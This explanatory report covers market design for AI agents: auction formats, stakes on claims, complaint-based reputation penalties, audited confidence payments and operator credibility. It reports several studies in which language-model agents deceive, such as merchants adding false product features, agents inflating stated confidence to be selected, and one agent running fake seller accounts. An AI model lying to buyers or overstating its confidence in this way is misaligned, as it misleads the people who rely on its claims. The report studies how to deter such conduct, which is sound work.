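In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude turned down its favourite school. The prompt may have encouraged this by saying that a refused school would remain available, even though another student could take it first.

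### Describing a sealed bid as a clock

Shah and colleagues tested whether describing a clock auction to agents was enough, without running one. Agents still submitted one sealed bid in a second-price auction, but the instructions described the bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out of an auction with a rising clock. The errors below are percentages of the average value.

| Model | Error, usual description | Error, clock description | Bids within 2% of value |
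|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% → 37% |

GPT-4o clearly improved. Claude's average error fell a little, but far fewer of its bids were close to truthful, because it went from a mix of high and low bids to underbidding slightly almost everywhere. Gemini's error nearly doubled. Shah and colleagues point out that it already bid closest to its true value and so had little to gain, which explains why it didn't improve but not why it got worse.

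The test is presented as a check on whether models respond like the people in Berlin, but those people benefited from watching a clock, not from reading about one. In the first round, before anyone had seen the clock run, people who had read that it would act out their sealed bids did no better than people in an ordinary sealed auction. So the human evidence gives little reason to expect a new description to work on its own. A platform that wants to use such a description should test it on each model it expects to admit.

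### Different models under the same rule

Models differed even more in Albayaydh and Zhao's second-price auctions, where Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 1 of 30.

The experiment's design makes this contrast less informative than it looks. The winning agent's value seems to have been 90 in every trial, so the 30 trials repeat one situation and don't show how either model would bid with other values. The truthfulness score covers only the winning bid and requires it to match the agent's value exactly, so a bid of 89 counts as untruthful, just like a bid of 75. Both models come from the Llama family and ran on the same provider's service.

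In an early run, the larger model appeared less truthful because the software took the first number in each response as the bid, although the bid came last. Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the error and ran the test again.

The comparison shows that a platform can't check for truthful bidding by looking only at who wins. The item went to the right bidder every time with both models, because the winner's value was far above the others. If the values had been closer, the smaller model's errors would sometimes have made it lose the item or overpay.

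### What changes with stronger models

Better explanations and formats can do little for models that already bid truthfully. *Engineering Simplicity* also tested four stronger models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of GPT-5. Their average error was $0.03 when they read the ordinary second-price description, and neither of the explanations that had helped the weaker models made a difference.

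But an unfamiliar description could still mislead them. One version of the rules described the highest rival bid as a "price to win", which the winner would pay. This is accurate, and economists have proposed similar descriptions to make it easier to see that truthful bidding is safe. With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the formula for a different kind of auction, the first-price auction, in which each of three bidders should offer two thirds of their value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. For capable models, it may be safest to use the standard name and wording of a well-known rule.

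A clear rule doesn't restrain an agent that understands it and profits by lying. In Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions, GPT-5-mini already shaded its bids below its true value almost perfectly. Explaining that rule better would only help a weaker agent hide its value more accurately.

Even obvious strategy-proofness covers only what agents do inside the auction. Li's definition assumes that the rules describe everything participants can do to each other, including after the auction. In a clock auction, Ana's agent can see that it should stay in until the price reaches $100, but it can still gain by convincing Ben's agent that the camera is faulty.

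## Making false claims costly

Rules for closing, activity and payment cover an agent's bids, but not its claim that a camera is faulty, its stated confidence in an answer, or its promise to deliver by Friday. Such statements can't be checked immediately, but they can often be checked later, so a designer can penalize agents for statements that turn out to be false.

### How large a stake has to be

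A stake is money that an agent puts up behind a claim and loses if the claim proves false. Suppose a seller's agent can earn the seller $20 more by falsely claiming that a camera's sticky shutter works. Buyers catch one in four of these lies, and when they do, the seller refunds the $20 and loses the stake.

The lie then earns $20 three times in four, which averages $15, and costs the seller its stake one time in four. The average loss exceeds $15 only if the stake is above $60. In general, if a lie gains *g* over the truth and buyers catch it with probability *p*, the stake *w* has to satisfy

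*w* > *g* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If a caught liar loses the stake but keeps the $20, the requirement becomes *w* > *g*/*p*, so the minimum stake is always *g* higher. The table shows both minimum stakes for a $20 lie.

| Share of lies caught | Stake must exceed (gain refunded) | Stake must exceed (gain kept) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.22 | $22.22 |
| 50% | $20 | $40 |
| 25% | $60 | $80 |
| 10% | $180 | $200 |
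| 5% | $380 | $400 |
| 1% | $1,980 | $2,000 |

The necessary stake rises steeply as detection gets rarer, so better checking is often cheaper than a bigger stake. Suppose an inspection costs $2 and always uncovers a lie. Inspecting half of all claims instead of a quarter costs the platform another 50 cents per claim and cuts the necessary stake from $60 to $20.

### Staked claims in a simulated shop

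*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that staked claims limited deceptive selling in an experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), appears to describe the same experiment and gives the details.

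Each participant shopped for up to seven rounds among seven sellers that all advertised their products as high quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying. Half the participants saw only the sellers' ratings. For the other half, sellers could also add a stake, which appeared as a badge on the advertisement. A cheated buyer could pay a small fee to challenge a staked claim and collect the stake. The software had access to every product's true quality, so it judged every challenge correctly.

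| What the seller does | Profit per sale |
|---|---|
| Tells the truth, no stake | 4 |
| Tells the truth, with a stake | 6 |
| Lies, no stake | 8 |
| Lies with a stake, and the buyer challenges | 2 |

A bad product cost 4 less to make than a good one, and the stake was 8. Lying with a stake therefore earned less than honesty as long as buyers challenged more than half of the false claims. But a sale made by lying without a stake was still the most profitable kind, so the scheme depended on buyers avoiding advertisements without a badge.

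They largely did. The paper's statistical model implies that, at a neutral rating, a product sold about 0.37 units per round in the market with ratings only. In the market with stakes, a staked product sold about 0.49 and an unstaked one about 0.19. Staked products also made their first sale more than three rounds sooner than unstaked ones in the same market.

However, total sales were 11.4% lower with stakes, and buyers were worse off. Staked products cost 20% more and buyers had no extra money to spend, which could account for the whole drop in sales. The stakes seem to have moved sales between sellers without adding new sales. *Steering in Online Markets* (Barach, Golden and Horton, 2019) reports a similar result from a real labour market, where the platform's money-back guarantees steered buyers towards the guaranteed sellers but didn't raise total sales.

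The sellers in the working paper were scripted programs. One always cheated, for example, and another stayed honest until near the end. A seller scripted to cheat can't decide that a stake makes lying too expensive, so the experiment is better evidence that buyers trust stakes than that stakes make agents honest. The paper reports fewer false claims in the market with stakes, but notes that this result still needs a statistical test.

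### Penalties based on complaints

Real platforms often have no one who knows whether a seller's claim is true. They have only complaints to go on, some of them made mistakenly by satisfied buyers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for this situation and tested it on language-model merchants that wrote listings for products from real catalogues.

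When the merchants competed for sales, 63% to 80% of the features they added to listings were false, despite instructions to be honest. Four language-model buyers strongly preferred listings with the false features.

In the proposed scheme, each merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which affects how much it sells. Reputation recovers gradually by itself, and after each round it falls by

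*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the merchant's complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ* forgives ordinary mistakes. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain in error, the threshold might be 7.5%. An honest merchant with a 5% complaint rate then loses nothing, while one with a 25% rate pays for the 17.5 points above the threshold.

The *λ* term increases the penalty for merchants with good reputations. Buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues set *λ* at about 3.6, which makes the penalty for a given excess 4.6 times as large at a perfect reputation as at zero.

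The platform doesn't need to know which claims are false, but it needs some assumptions. It uses the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints, which works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. It also has to assume how much a good reputation reduces complaints, because it never sees which buyers a seller misled.

Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat penalty on every complaint and 96% under each of three established methods for tracking reputation or complaints. The new penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models.

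The penalty worked mostly by sending fewer buyers to merchants who lied. On its own, it barely changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a fall in reputation was followed by a short note advising them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the merchants' memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

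A generic note sent at the same moments had no effect. Explaining in advance that lies would hurt reputation and sales didn't help much either, since about half of the added features were still false. These agents apparently had to lose sales and have the loss pointed out to them. A platform could send a note pointing out lost sales with each new rating, although a principal who profits from the lies could filter it out. The study used fairly old models, and newer ones may connect lying with lost sales without a note.

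### Remembering past lies

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, twenty GPT-5-mini agents shared a limited natural resource and announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. In some versions, each agent could also see how truthful its neighbours' past announcements had been. The game set no penalty for a bad record, so it was up to the other agents to act on it.

This memory left the overall rate of false announcements largely unchanged. It reduced broken promises of peace, but these made up no more than about 2% of announcements. In most of the lies, an agent made a threat and didn't carry it out, or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Neighbours may have had little reason to punish empty threats, which would explain why remembering them made no difference.

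The groups still preserved more of the shared resource with memory, 54% instead of 40% when the rules didn't permit lying and 61% instead of 46% when lying was allowed. Knowing whom to distrust may have helped agents protect themselves even though it didn't make their neighbours more honest.

A deposit would give an agent more reason to keep a promise, and it can be small if everyone can see whether the agent did so. In Shi and colleagues' token game, a player gained 2.5 tokens by breaking a promise to contribute five. Forfeiting a deposit of three tokens would have made that unprofitable.

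### Sellers with many identities

A bad rating matters little to a seller that can replace its account. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve sellers, in which one dishonest agent ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better, using a different writing style for each account. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the agent dropped the account and opened a new one with a starting rating of 0.8.

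With three false accounts, the dishonest agent took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers also became warier, and purchases fell from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers probably lost some business too.

Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the false accounts averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers didn't consistently use this difference. When there were six false accounts, their share of revenue fell by roughly 30% with a prompt that listed normal prices for each level of quality and warned that some sellers lie. Training a small model as a buyer helped less, raising the share of false listings it avoided from 88% to 92%.

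The starting rating is a weakness in these rules, because a proven cheat could almost double its rating by opening a new account. A platform could start newcomers lower, verify who owns each account, or require a deposit that an account forfeits for proven fraud. If a fraudulent account typically earns $500 before its rating collapses, the deposit has to be more than $500, and higher if some fraud goes unproven. All of these measures also make entry harder for honest newcomers.

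A stake on each claim avoids much of this problem, because a seller that loses $60 can't recover it by changing its name. Sellers in the staked-claims experiment could change brands for free after every round. Yang and colleagues didn't test their penalty on merchants that restart under new names, and it would be much weaker against them.

### Paying agents for accurate confidence

Some systems ask several agents for an answer and a probability that it is right, then use only the answers given the highest probabilities. An agent that benefits from being chosen has a reason to overstate its probability of being right.

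A scoring rule pays an agent according to the probability it stated and what turned out to be true. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use a version of the Brier score,

1 − (*r* − *y*)²,

where *r* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose an agent believes that its answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 0.60, it scores 0.84 when right and 0.64 when wrong, for an average of 0.76. If it reports 0.75, its average falls to about 0.74. Misstating a belief by *d* always costs *d*² on average, so honesty gives the best score.

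*LLM eBay* (2026) describes a marketplace for specialised language models and applies the same idea to claims about quality. The marketplace scores a seller's report by its squared distance from a verifier's measurement, so a seller does best by reporting what it expects the verifier to find.

An accuracy score may not deter exaggeration when the report also decides who gets selected, because a small exaggeration carries a tiny penalty but can win the whole benefit of selection. If selection is worth 0.5, an agent gains by exaggerating whenever its belief is less than 0.71 below the cutoff. Making the accuracy score count ten times as much reduces that distance only to 0.22, and an agent just below the cutoff can still exaggerate with almost no penalty.

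Zhou and colleagues tested this on 200 web-search questions. Six agents answered each question, and the system selected two. The agents stated their confidence, then restated it under different reward rules. When selection was the only reward, average confidence was 0.218 higher than when the researchers simply asked again, and 95.8% of the agents that had been below the cutoff moved above it. Adding the accuracy score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of them still crossed the cutoff.

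Their remedy is an audited payment rule. For example, the agent with the 60% belief might compete against a rival that reports 0.70 for a single place worth 0.5.

1. The platform selects the agent with the highest report and deducts the 0.5 benefit from its payment, so selection itself earns nothing.
2. It charges the selected agent for displacing the rival. This charge follows the logic of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments and equals the rival's reported 0.70.
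3. After the reports are in, it picks answers at random to check, including some that it didn't select.
4. If it checks the selected answer and finds it right, it pays that agent 1.
5. It also pays every agent it checks an accuracy score.

The platform divides the payments in the last two steps by the probability of a check. If it checks one answer in four, it pays four times as much for each one it checks, so the average payment stays the same. The table shows the agent's expected earnings under this rule and two simpler ones.

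| Payment rule | Reports 0.60, not selected | Reports 0.75, selected | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and accuracy score | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| The same, with the benefit deducted | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Audited rule | 0.76 | 0.64 | −0.12 |

Under the audited rule, the agent that exaggerates pays 0.70 for a place that earns it only 0.60 on average, and it also loses a little of its accuracy score. Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report is better for an agent than any other report, whatever the other agents say, if agents care only about their average payment in the current round and the platform measures the selection benefit correctly.

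Just deducting the benefit also makes honesty the best strategy, and it worked about as well in practice. Zhou and colleagues gave agents a calculator that listed the expected payment for each possible report, then let them choose which one to submit.

| Payment rule | Average distance from belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, benefit not deducted | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
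| Accuracy score, benefit deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited rule | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the flawed rule, the calculator raised the share of agents that exaggerated past the cutoff from 51.6% to 75.3%. As with first-price bids, agents that calculate better hide more when the rule rewards it. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either of the honest rules on agents without a calculator.

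The audited rule works better when agents miscalculate, because they lose more by exaggerating under it, so a small error is less likely to make a lie look profitable. In simulations with such errors, mistakes that changed the selection fell from 18.6% under the simpler rule to 11.2% under the audited rule.

Both rules depend heavily on the platform knowing what selection is worth. When its estimate was off by 5%, the audited rule made exactly the right selection 46.5% of the time, and the simpler rule about 15%. A company that pays its agent's developer for extra exposure could therefore bring back exaggeration without the platform knowing. The rules are better suited to an organisation that runs its own agents than to an open market, where outside payments are hard to see.

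### Penalties for honest sellers

A judge can also punish true claims by mistake. If an honest seller loses its stake with probability *e*, honesty has a cost too, and the necessary stake rises to

*w* > *g* × (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *e*).

If a lie is worth $20 to a seller and buyers catch it a quarter of the time, the minimum stake that deters it is $60, provided honest sellers never lose their stakes by mistake. If they do 5% of the time, the minimum rises to $75 and an honest seller loses an average of $3.75 per claim. At 15%, the minimum is $150 and the average loss is $22.50, which is more than the lie was worth. If honest sellers lose their stakes as often as liars do, no stake can deter lying.

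Penalties based on complaints have the same limit. Yang and colleagues calculated that a careful liar who stayed just under the complaint threshold could mislead 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions, and 12.5% when a fifth of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. The penalty failed completely once complaints from misled buyers became too rare to stand out from mistaken ones.

Buyers may also accuse honest sellers on purpose. In the staked-claims experiment, some challenged true claims in the hope of winning the stake. They lost their fee each time because the judge was perfect, but a less reliable judge would sometimes have rewarded them. If a challenge costs 10% of the stake and a successful challenger wins the whole stake, challenging is profitable on average whenever the chance of winning is above 10%.

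A higher fee would discourage false challenges, but also some justified ones, which would lower the detection rate. Paying the buyer only what the lie cost them may be better. The rest of the stake shouldn't go to the platform if the platform also judges the dispute, because it would then profit from ruling against sellers.

### Weak audits and vague claims

Deterrence depends on the detection rate for the particular lie an agent chooses. If inspectors always test a camera's lens and battery but never its shutter, sellers will lie about the shutter. The guarantee in *LLM eBay* explicitly excludes sellers that target the verifier or coordinate with each other. Targeting is harder when inspectors choose randomly what to check after agents have made their claims.

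Rare audits also make payments erratic, even when the average is right. When Zhou and colleagues simulated checking 10% of answers, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking, and in more than half of the rounds the platform checked nobody. A large firm can absorb these swings over thousands of claims, but a small one may prefer not to take part.

Agents can also avoid penalties by leaving out bad news, as they did in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, or by making claims too vague to disprove, such as that a camera "takes lovely pictures". *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models a seller that faces fines for misleading advice and can choose both how biased and how precise its advice is.

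The platform can attach the stake to specific questions, such as whether the shutter works at every speed, and show buyers which questions the seller didn't answer. This covers only defects the platform thought to ask about.

### Honest sellers with little money

A $60 stake on each of 50 listings ties up $3,000. A firm that can borrow at 10% a year pays about 49 cents in interest per listing per month. A seller without savings or credit may have to leave the market, or sell without a stake and look dishonest.

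The platform could hold back part of the buyer's payment until the challenge period ends, so the seller needs no money in advance. This works if the price is higher than the stake. A guarantor could also put up the money for a fee, though it would have to judge which sellers are honest. More frequent checks help everyone because they reduce the stake.

Reputation penalties don't require savings, so they suit small sellers that expect to make many more sales. They deter a seller much less if it plans to leave soon or has no record to lose. A stake suits newcomers better, and in the staked-claims experiment it helped unknown brands make their first sale.

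Sellers can't stake more than they have. If buyers catch one lie in ten, a seller who would gain $20 from an undetected lie has to stake more than $180 to make lying unprofitable, and a seller with only $100 can't. The platform then has to check more often, find a guarantor or limit what that seller may claim.

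## Where changing the rules does not stop concealment

Stakes and inspections help with claims that someone can check later, but nobody can inspect what a camera is worth to Ana. When her agent bargains with a single seller, no rule can remove its reason to hide that value without giving up something else. Changing the rules can also fail because operators may break them, principals may mislead their own agents, and some agents cheat whether or not they benefit.

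### Bargaining between one buyer and one seller

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that bargaining can't be honest, efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised all at once. A camera sale shows why.

Suppose Ana's value and the seller's cost could each be anything from $0 to $200, with every amount equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. For honesty to be Ana's best choice whatever the seller's cost, the price she pays can't depend on what her agent states. For her also to buy exactly when her value is above the cost, that price must equal the cost. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive Ana's value. If her value is $100 and the cost is $60, Ana pays $60, the seller receives $100, and someone else has to supply the missing $40, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

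Averaged over all the pairs that could meet, the missing amount is about $33. Myerson and Satterthwaite asked less of the rule than this. Honesty had to be best only when the other side was honest too, and each side, knowing its own figure, had only to expect no loss on average. They proved that the subsidy still can't be smaller than

∫ Pr(cost < *t*) × Pr(value > *t*) d*t*,

where *t* runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. For the camera, this again comes to about $33.

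The proof assumes that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, that both sides care only about their average profit, and that each figure can be any amount within its range, with the two ranges overlapping. Without the last assumption, the result can fail. If the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 allows the only worthwhile trade, and neither side gains by lying.

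Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. For the camera, the best possible rule completes a trade only when the value is at least $50 above the cost. The halfway-price rule achieves this in an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, although both agents misstate their figures. The buyer's agent states two thirds of the value plus about $17, and the seller's agent states two thirds of the cost plus $50. If the seller's cost is $60, Ana's agent states about $83 and the seller's agent states $90. The trade fails, although it would have been worth $40.

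| Rule | Worthwhile trades completed | Share of possible gains | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subsidy of $33 per meeting | 100% | 100% | best for both sides |
| Halfway price | 56% | 84% | not an equilibrium |
| Fixed price of $100 | 50% | 75% | best for both sides |

Under the halfway price, 44% of the trades fail but only 16% of the gains are lost, because the trades that fail are the least valuable. A designer who mainly wants openness could choose the fixed price and give up another nine percentage points of the gains. The platform could also ask for true figures and shade them itself, as the revelation principle allows. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but the same trades fail as under the halfway price.

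An operator can't see the lost trades directly, but near misses are a useful sign. If agents shade their figures as in this equilibrium, a worthwhile trade has been lost whenever the seller's stated figure exceeds the buyer's by less than about $33. The best remedy is usually to bring in more buyers and sellers, because the loss shrinks towards zero as a market grows. A company whose own agents trade with each other can instead require them to take part. It could then use an earlier rule, cited by Myerson and Satterthwaite, under which agents report honestly and every worthwhile trade happens without a subsidy, although some traders expect to lose.

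Strong risk aversion can also remove the conflict. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia find that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if the deal is large compared with their wealth. This probably matters more for someone selling a house than for an agent buying a firm's hundredth camera.

Full openness isn't always the right aim either. Shimer and Werning show in *Efficiency and Information Transmission in Bilateral Trading* that when one side's information affects what the item is worth to the other, and either side can walk away after learning the price, the best arrangement may have to keep some of that information hidden.

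### Operators that break their own rules

If the platform shades both agents' offers for them, the agents have to tell it their true limits, and a dishonest platform can exploit that information. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) describes a middleman who takes a seller's price, quotes the buyer a higher one and keeps the difference. Neither side notices, because each sees only its own dealings with the middleman.

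Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the operator can't profit from breaking the rules in any way that looks innocent to every bidder. The invented $99 bid against Ana breaks the rules in this way, because a real rival could have bid $99. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer's full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

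"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that an auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can't be sealed, strategy-proof and credible at once. The proof covers auctions with independent private values in which only the winner pays.

| Auction | Single sealed round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

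A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows it should pay exactly what it bid. In an ascending auction, the risk of losing the sale deters the seller from inventing rivals. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between $0 and $200, the seller has no use for the camera, and bidding starts at $100. The last real rival leaves at $120, so an honest seller would sell to the remaining bidder at that price. If the seller invents a rival who stays until $130, the real bidder is still there 87.5% of the time, so the seller earns $113.75 on average, less than the $120 from selling honestly.

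This depends on the $100 starting price. If bidding had started at zero and the last real rival had left at $60, pushing the price to $70 with fake bids would have raised the seller's average revenue from $60 to $65. A designer who wants to discourage fake bids should therefore let sellers openly set an adequate minimum price.

Fake bids seem to be common where platforms rely on policing. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shills, who bid for the seller to push up the price. eBay bans the practice, while Christie's openly reserves the auctioneer's right to "move the bidding backwards or forwards".

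Even an ascending auction fails if the seller knows the bidder's limit. A seller who has learned that Ana would pay $100 can safely invent a rival who keeps bidding until $99. A seller could easily learn an AI agent's limit, because the agent might mention it in a conversation, or the seller's platform might also host the agent.

The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, makes fake bids unprofitable because a fake bid ends the auction and leaves the seller with the camera. Komo and colleagues prove that, among revenue-maximising auctions with public bidding, only this format does so even when the seller knows every bidder's value. But it brings back shading, because the winner pays the price it accepted and Ana's agent therefore gains by waiting until the price is below $100.

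A first-price auction can also fail if bidders don't know the seller's cost. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two bidders, scaled up here to dollar amounts. Each bidder is equally likely to value the item at $60 or $120. A seller with no cost is supposed to invite bids of $60 or $100, while a seller with a cost of $42 is supposed to insist on $120.

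Suppose a seller whose item costs it nothing contacts the bidders one at a time, and the first bids $100. If the seller follows the rules, the sale brings in $100. If it instead tells the second bidder that the minimum is $120, that bidder pays it half the time, and otherwise the first bidder still pays $100, so the seller averages $110. The second bidder can't detect the breach, because a seller with a higher cost would have quoted the same minimum. An agent that expects this trick will bid less when the seller contacts it before the other bidders.

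Announcing the minimum publicly before anyone bids solves this problem, unless the seller makes a private deal with one bidder before the announcement. Banchio and colleagues show that the ascending auction resists both tricks.

Principals can look for winning prices that repeatedly land just below their maximum. An honest platform can look for accounts that bid on one seller's items, often raise the price and almost never win. The safest response is an ascending auction with a public minimum price, run so that neither the platform nor the seller holds the agents' maximums. If the market has time for only one sealed round, a first-price auction with a public minimum is easier to trust than a second-price one, though agents will bid less than the item is worth to them.

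### Information that others will use later

An operator can follow the rules of one sale and still use what it learns to charge more in a later one. So even a posted price, which gives a one-time buyer no reason to hide anything, can lead a repeat buyer to conceal information.

Suppose a garage's agent needs a part worth $100 this week and may need another next week. The supplier asks $80. If the agent buys, the supplier infers that the part is valuable to the garage and asks $95 next time. If the agent refuses, the supplier asks $55.

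| | This week's gain | Next week's gain, if the garage returns |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | $20 | $5 |
| Refuse now | 0 | $45 |

Refusing costs the garage $20 now but gains it $40 next week if it returns, so refusing is profitable whenever the chance of returning is above 50%. With ten more purchases ahead at those prices, the agent would refuse even if the first part were worth far more. The supplier also loses a sale that both sides wanted.

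*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a similar problem for a regulator that pays people to choose sustainable options. The regulator estimates each person's type from their past choices and adjusts its offers. A person can imitate another type to influence those offers, but only by making choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The model compares the person's loss from those choices with their gain from better offers later.

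An operator might notice that returning agents refuse prices that one-time buyers with similar needs accept. It might also see an agent refuse a price and then pay almost as much a week later. Neither pattern proves concealment, since needs and budgets change.

The most direct remedy is to stop each garage's history from affecting the price it pays. The supplier could charge every garage the same price, or agree on a price for all ten parts in advance. A clock auction also helps, because it keeps the winner's limit private. A promise to ignore past bids is weaker, since the supplier profits by secretly breaking it. An outside party that holds the records could make the promise more believable.

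Reputation penalties depend on records of past behaviour, so a platform shouldn't delete everything. It can keep the records of false claims and broken promises but discard the limits and refused prices that a seller could use against a buyer.

### Principals who misinform their own agents

A principal can also hide information from its own agent. If Ana tells her agent the camera is worth only $85 to her, an honest agent will state $85 under the halfway rule, and she gets the discount. Training agents to tell the truth doesn't prevent this, because the agent believes what it states.

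Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that users can gain by misinforming their own bidding programs even in second-price auctions. In their simulations, two programs bid against each other in a long series of auctions, and each user gave their program a fixed value. The programs used multiplicative weights, a learning method that gives every possible bid a weight and raises the weights of bids that would have earned more.

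Suppose one user values the item at $100 and the other at $50. The first user's program soon learns to bid above $50 and wins every time. The second program never bids above $50, so from then on it earns nothing no matter what it bids. Since every bid earns the same, it can't learn which is best, and its bids stay scattered between $0 and $50. The winner pays about $27 on average instead of $50.

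This gives a user with a lower value a reason to exaggerate. Someone who values the item at $40 should lose to a rival who values it at $50. But if that user tells the program the item is worth $100, the program wins at an average price of about $27, for an average gain of about $13, and the item goes to the person who values it less.

Exaggeration is profitable only while the rival's scattered bids average less than the user's true value. The user with a $40 value therefore profits only if the rival reports a value somewhat below $80. Above that, the program keeps winning but pays more than the item is worth.

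In first-price auctions, the bidding programs settled on a price close to the second-highest value, so users had no reason to misinform them. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for a broad class of learning programs, provided the pattern of bids stabilises. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's results for Q-learning programs favoured the second-price rule, so the better payment rule depends on how the agents learn.

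The problem also arises outside auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers two firms that each tell an agent their production costs and let it repeatedly choose how much to produce. If honest reports earn each firm $100, a firm that understates its cost when the other doesn't can earn $112.50, because its agent produces more and the other firm's agent responds by producing less. But when both firms understate their costs, they produce so much that the price falls and each earns only $72. Both would be better off if neither could mislead its agent, but a firm that stops on its own earns even less.

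Second-price auctions have a technical remedy, which is to add a little randomness. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that this leads learning programs to bid their users' stated values. Because the lower bidder occasionally wins, its program can learn which bids work better. The randomness can be small enough to leave the auction almost unchanged. Once the losing bids are accurate, a user who exaggerates to win should have to pay more than the item is worth.

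Randomness sometimes gives the item to the wrong bidder, so the seller loses some revenue. Aggarwal and colleagues show that the seller can reduce this loss by using a random auction for an initial period and then switching to an ordinary second-price auction. The seller has to choose the switching time in advance so that bidders can't influence it.

Language-model agents that understand the second-price rule would bid their stated values from the start. Ana's rival would then bid $50 instead of varying amounts below it, and exaggeration would mostly fail. Ana's false $85 limit is a harder problem, because it works with any agent that follows instructions faithfully.

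A version of the same problem arises in online advertising, where advertisers give bidding programs their budgets and targets. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) examines whether advertisers gain by misreporting these limits, and concludes that they have less reason to when competition for every ad is intense. The answer also depends on how strict the test is. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) describes an earlier standard that requires every outcome after an honest report to be at least as good as every outcome after a false one. It proposes requiring only that an advertiser never strictly prefers to misreport.

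An operator can look for principals whose behaviour doesn't match the limits they gave. A buyer might raise a supposedly firm $85 limit minutes after a deal fails, or declare a limit of $100 but pause the agent whenever prices pass $40. Some principals will have changed their minds, so one such case is weak evidence that the limit was false. The designer's best response is to calculate what the principal gains from a false instruction, as well as what the agent gains from a false statement, and to change the rule if either would gain.

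### Models that change the rules without being used

Principals also choose which model to send, and the models available to them can affect which rules a regulator picks. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied this using about 80,000 simulated games among 13 models. The games involved dividing a sum of money, trading an item and persuading someone to buy a product.

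In one analysis, a regulator chooses the rules to make outcomes as fair or as efficient as possible. It can decide, for example, whether agents know certain private facts about each other, whether they may write freely and how many rounds they get. Two principals, Alice and Bob, then choose the models that serve them best under those rules. When a new model comes out, the regulator reconsiders the rules.

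The table follows one bargaining example in which the regulator wanted fairness.

| | Before the release | New model available, old rules | New model available, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness score | 1.00 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Who uses the new model | – | Alice | nobody |
| Alice's payoff | 0.49 | – | 0.52 |
| Bob's payoff | 0.50 | – | 0.46 |

Under the original rules, Alice would have switched to the new model, making the outcome less fair. The regulator changed the rules to limit this unfairness, and under the new rules nobody wanted to use the new model. But the new rules suited Alice better than the original ones, so she benefited from the new model without using it.

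Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. For each type of game and goal, they compared more than 50,000 model releases, many of which helped one principal and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

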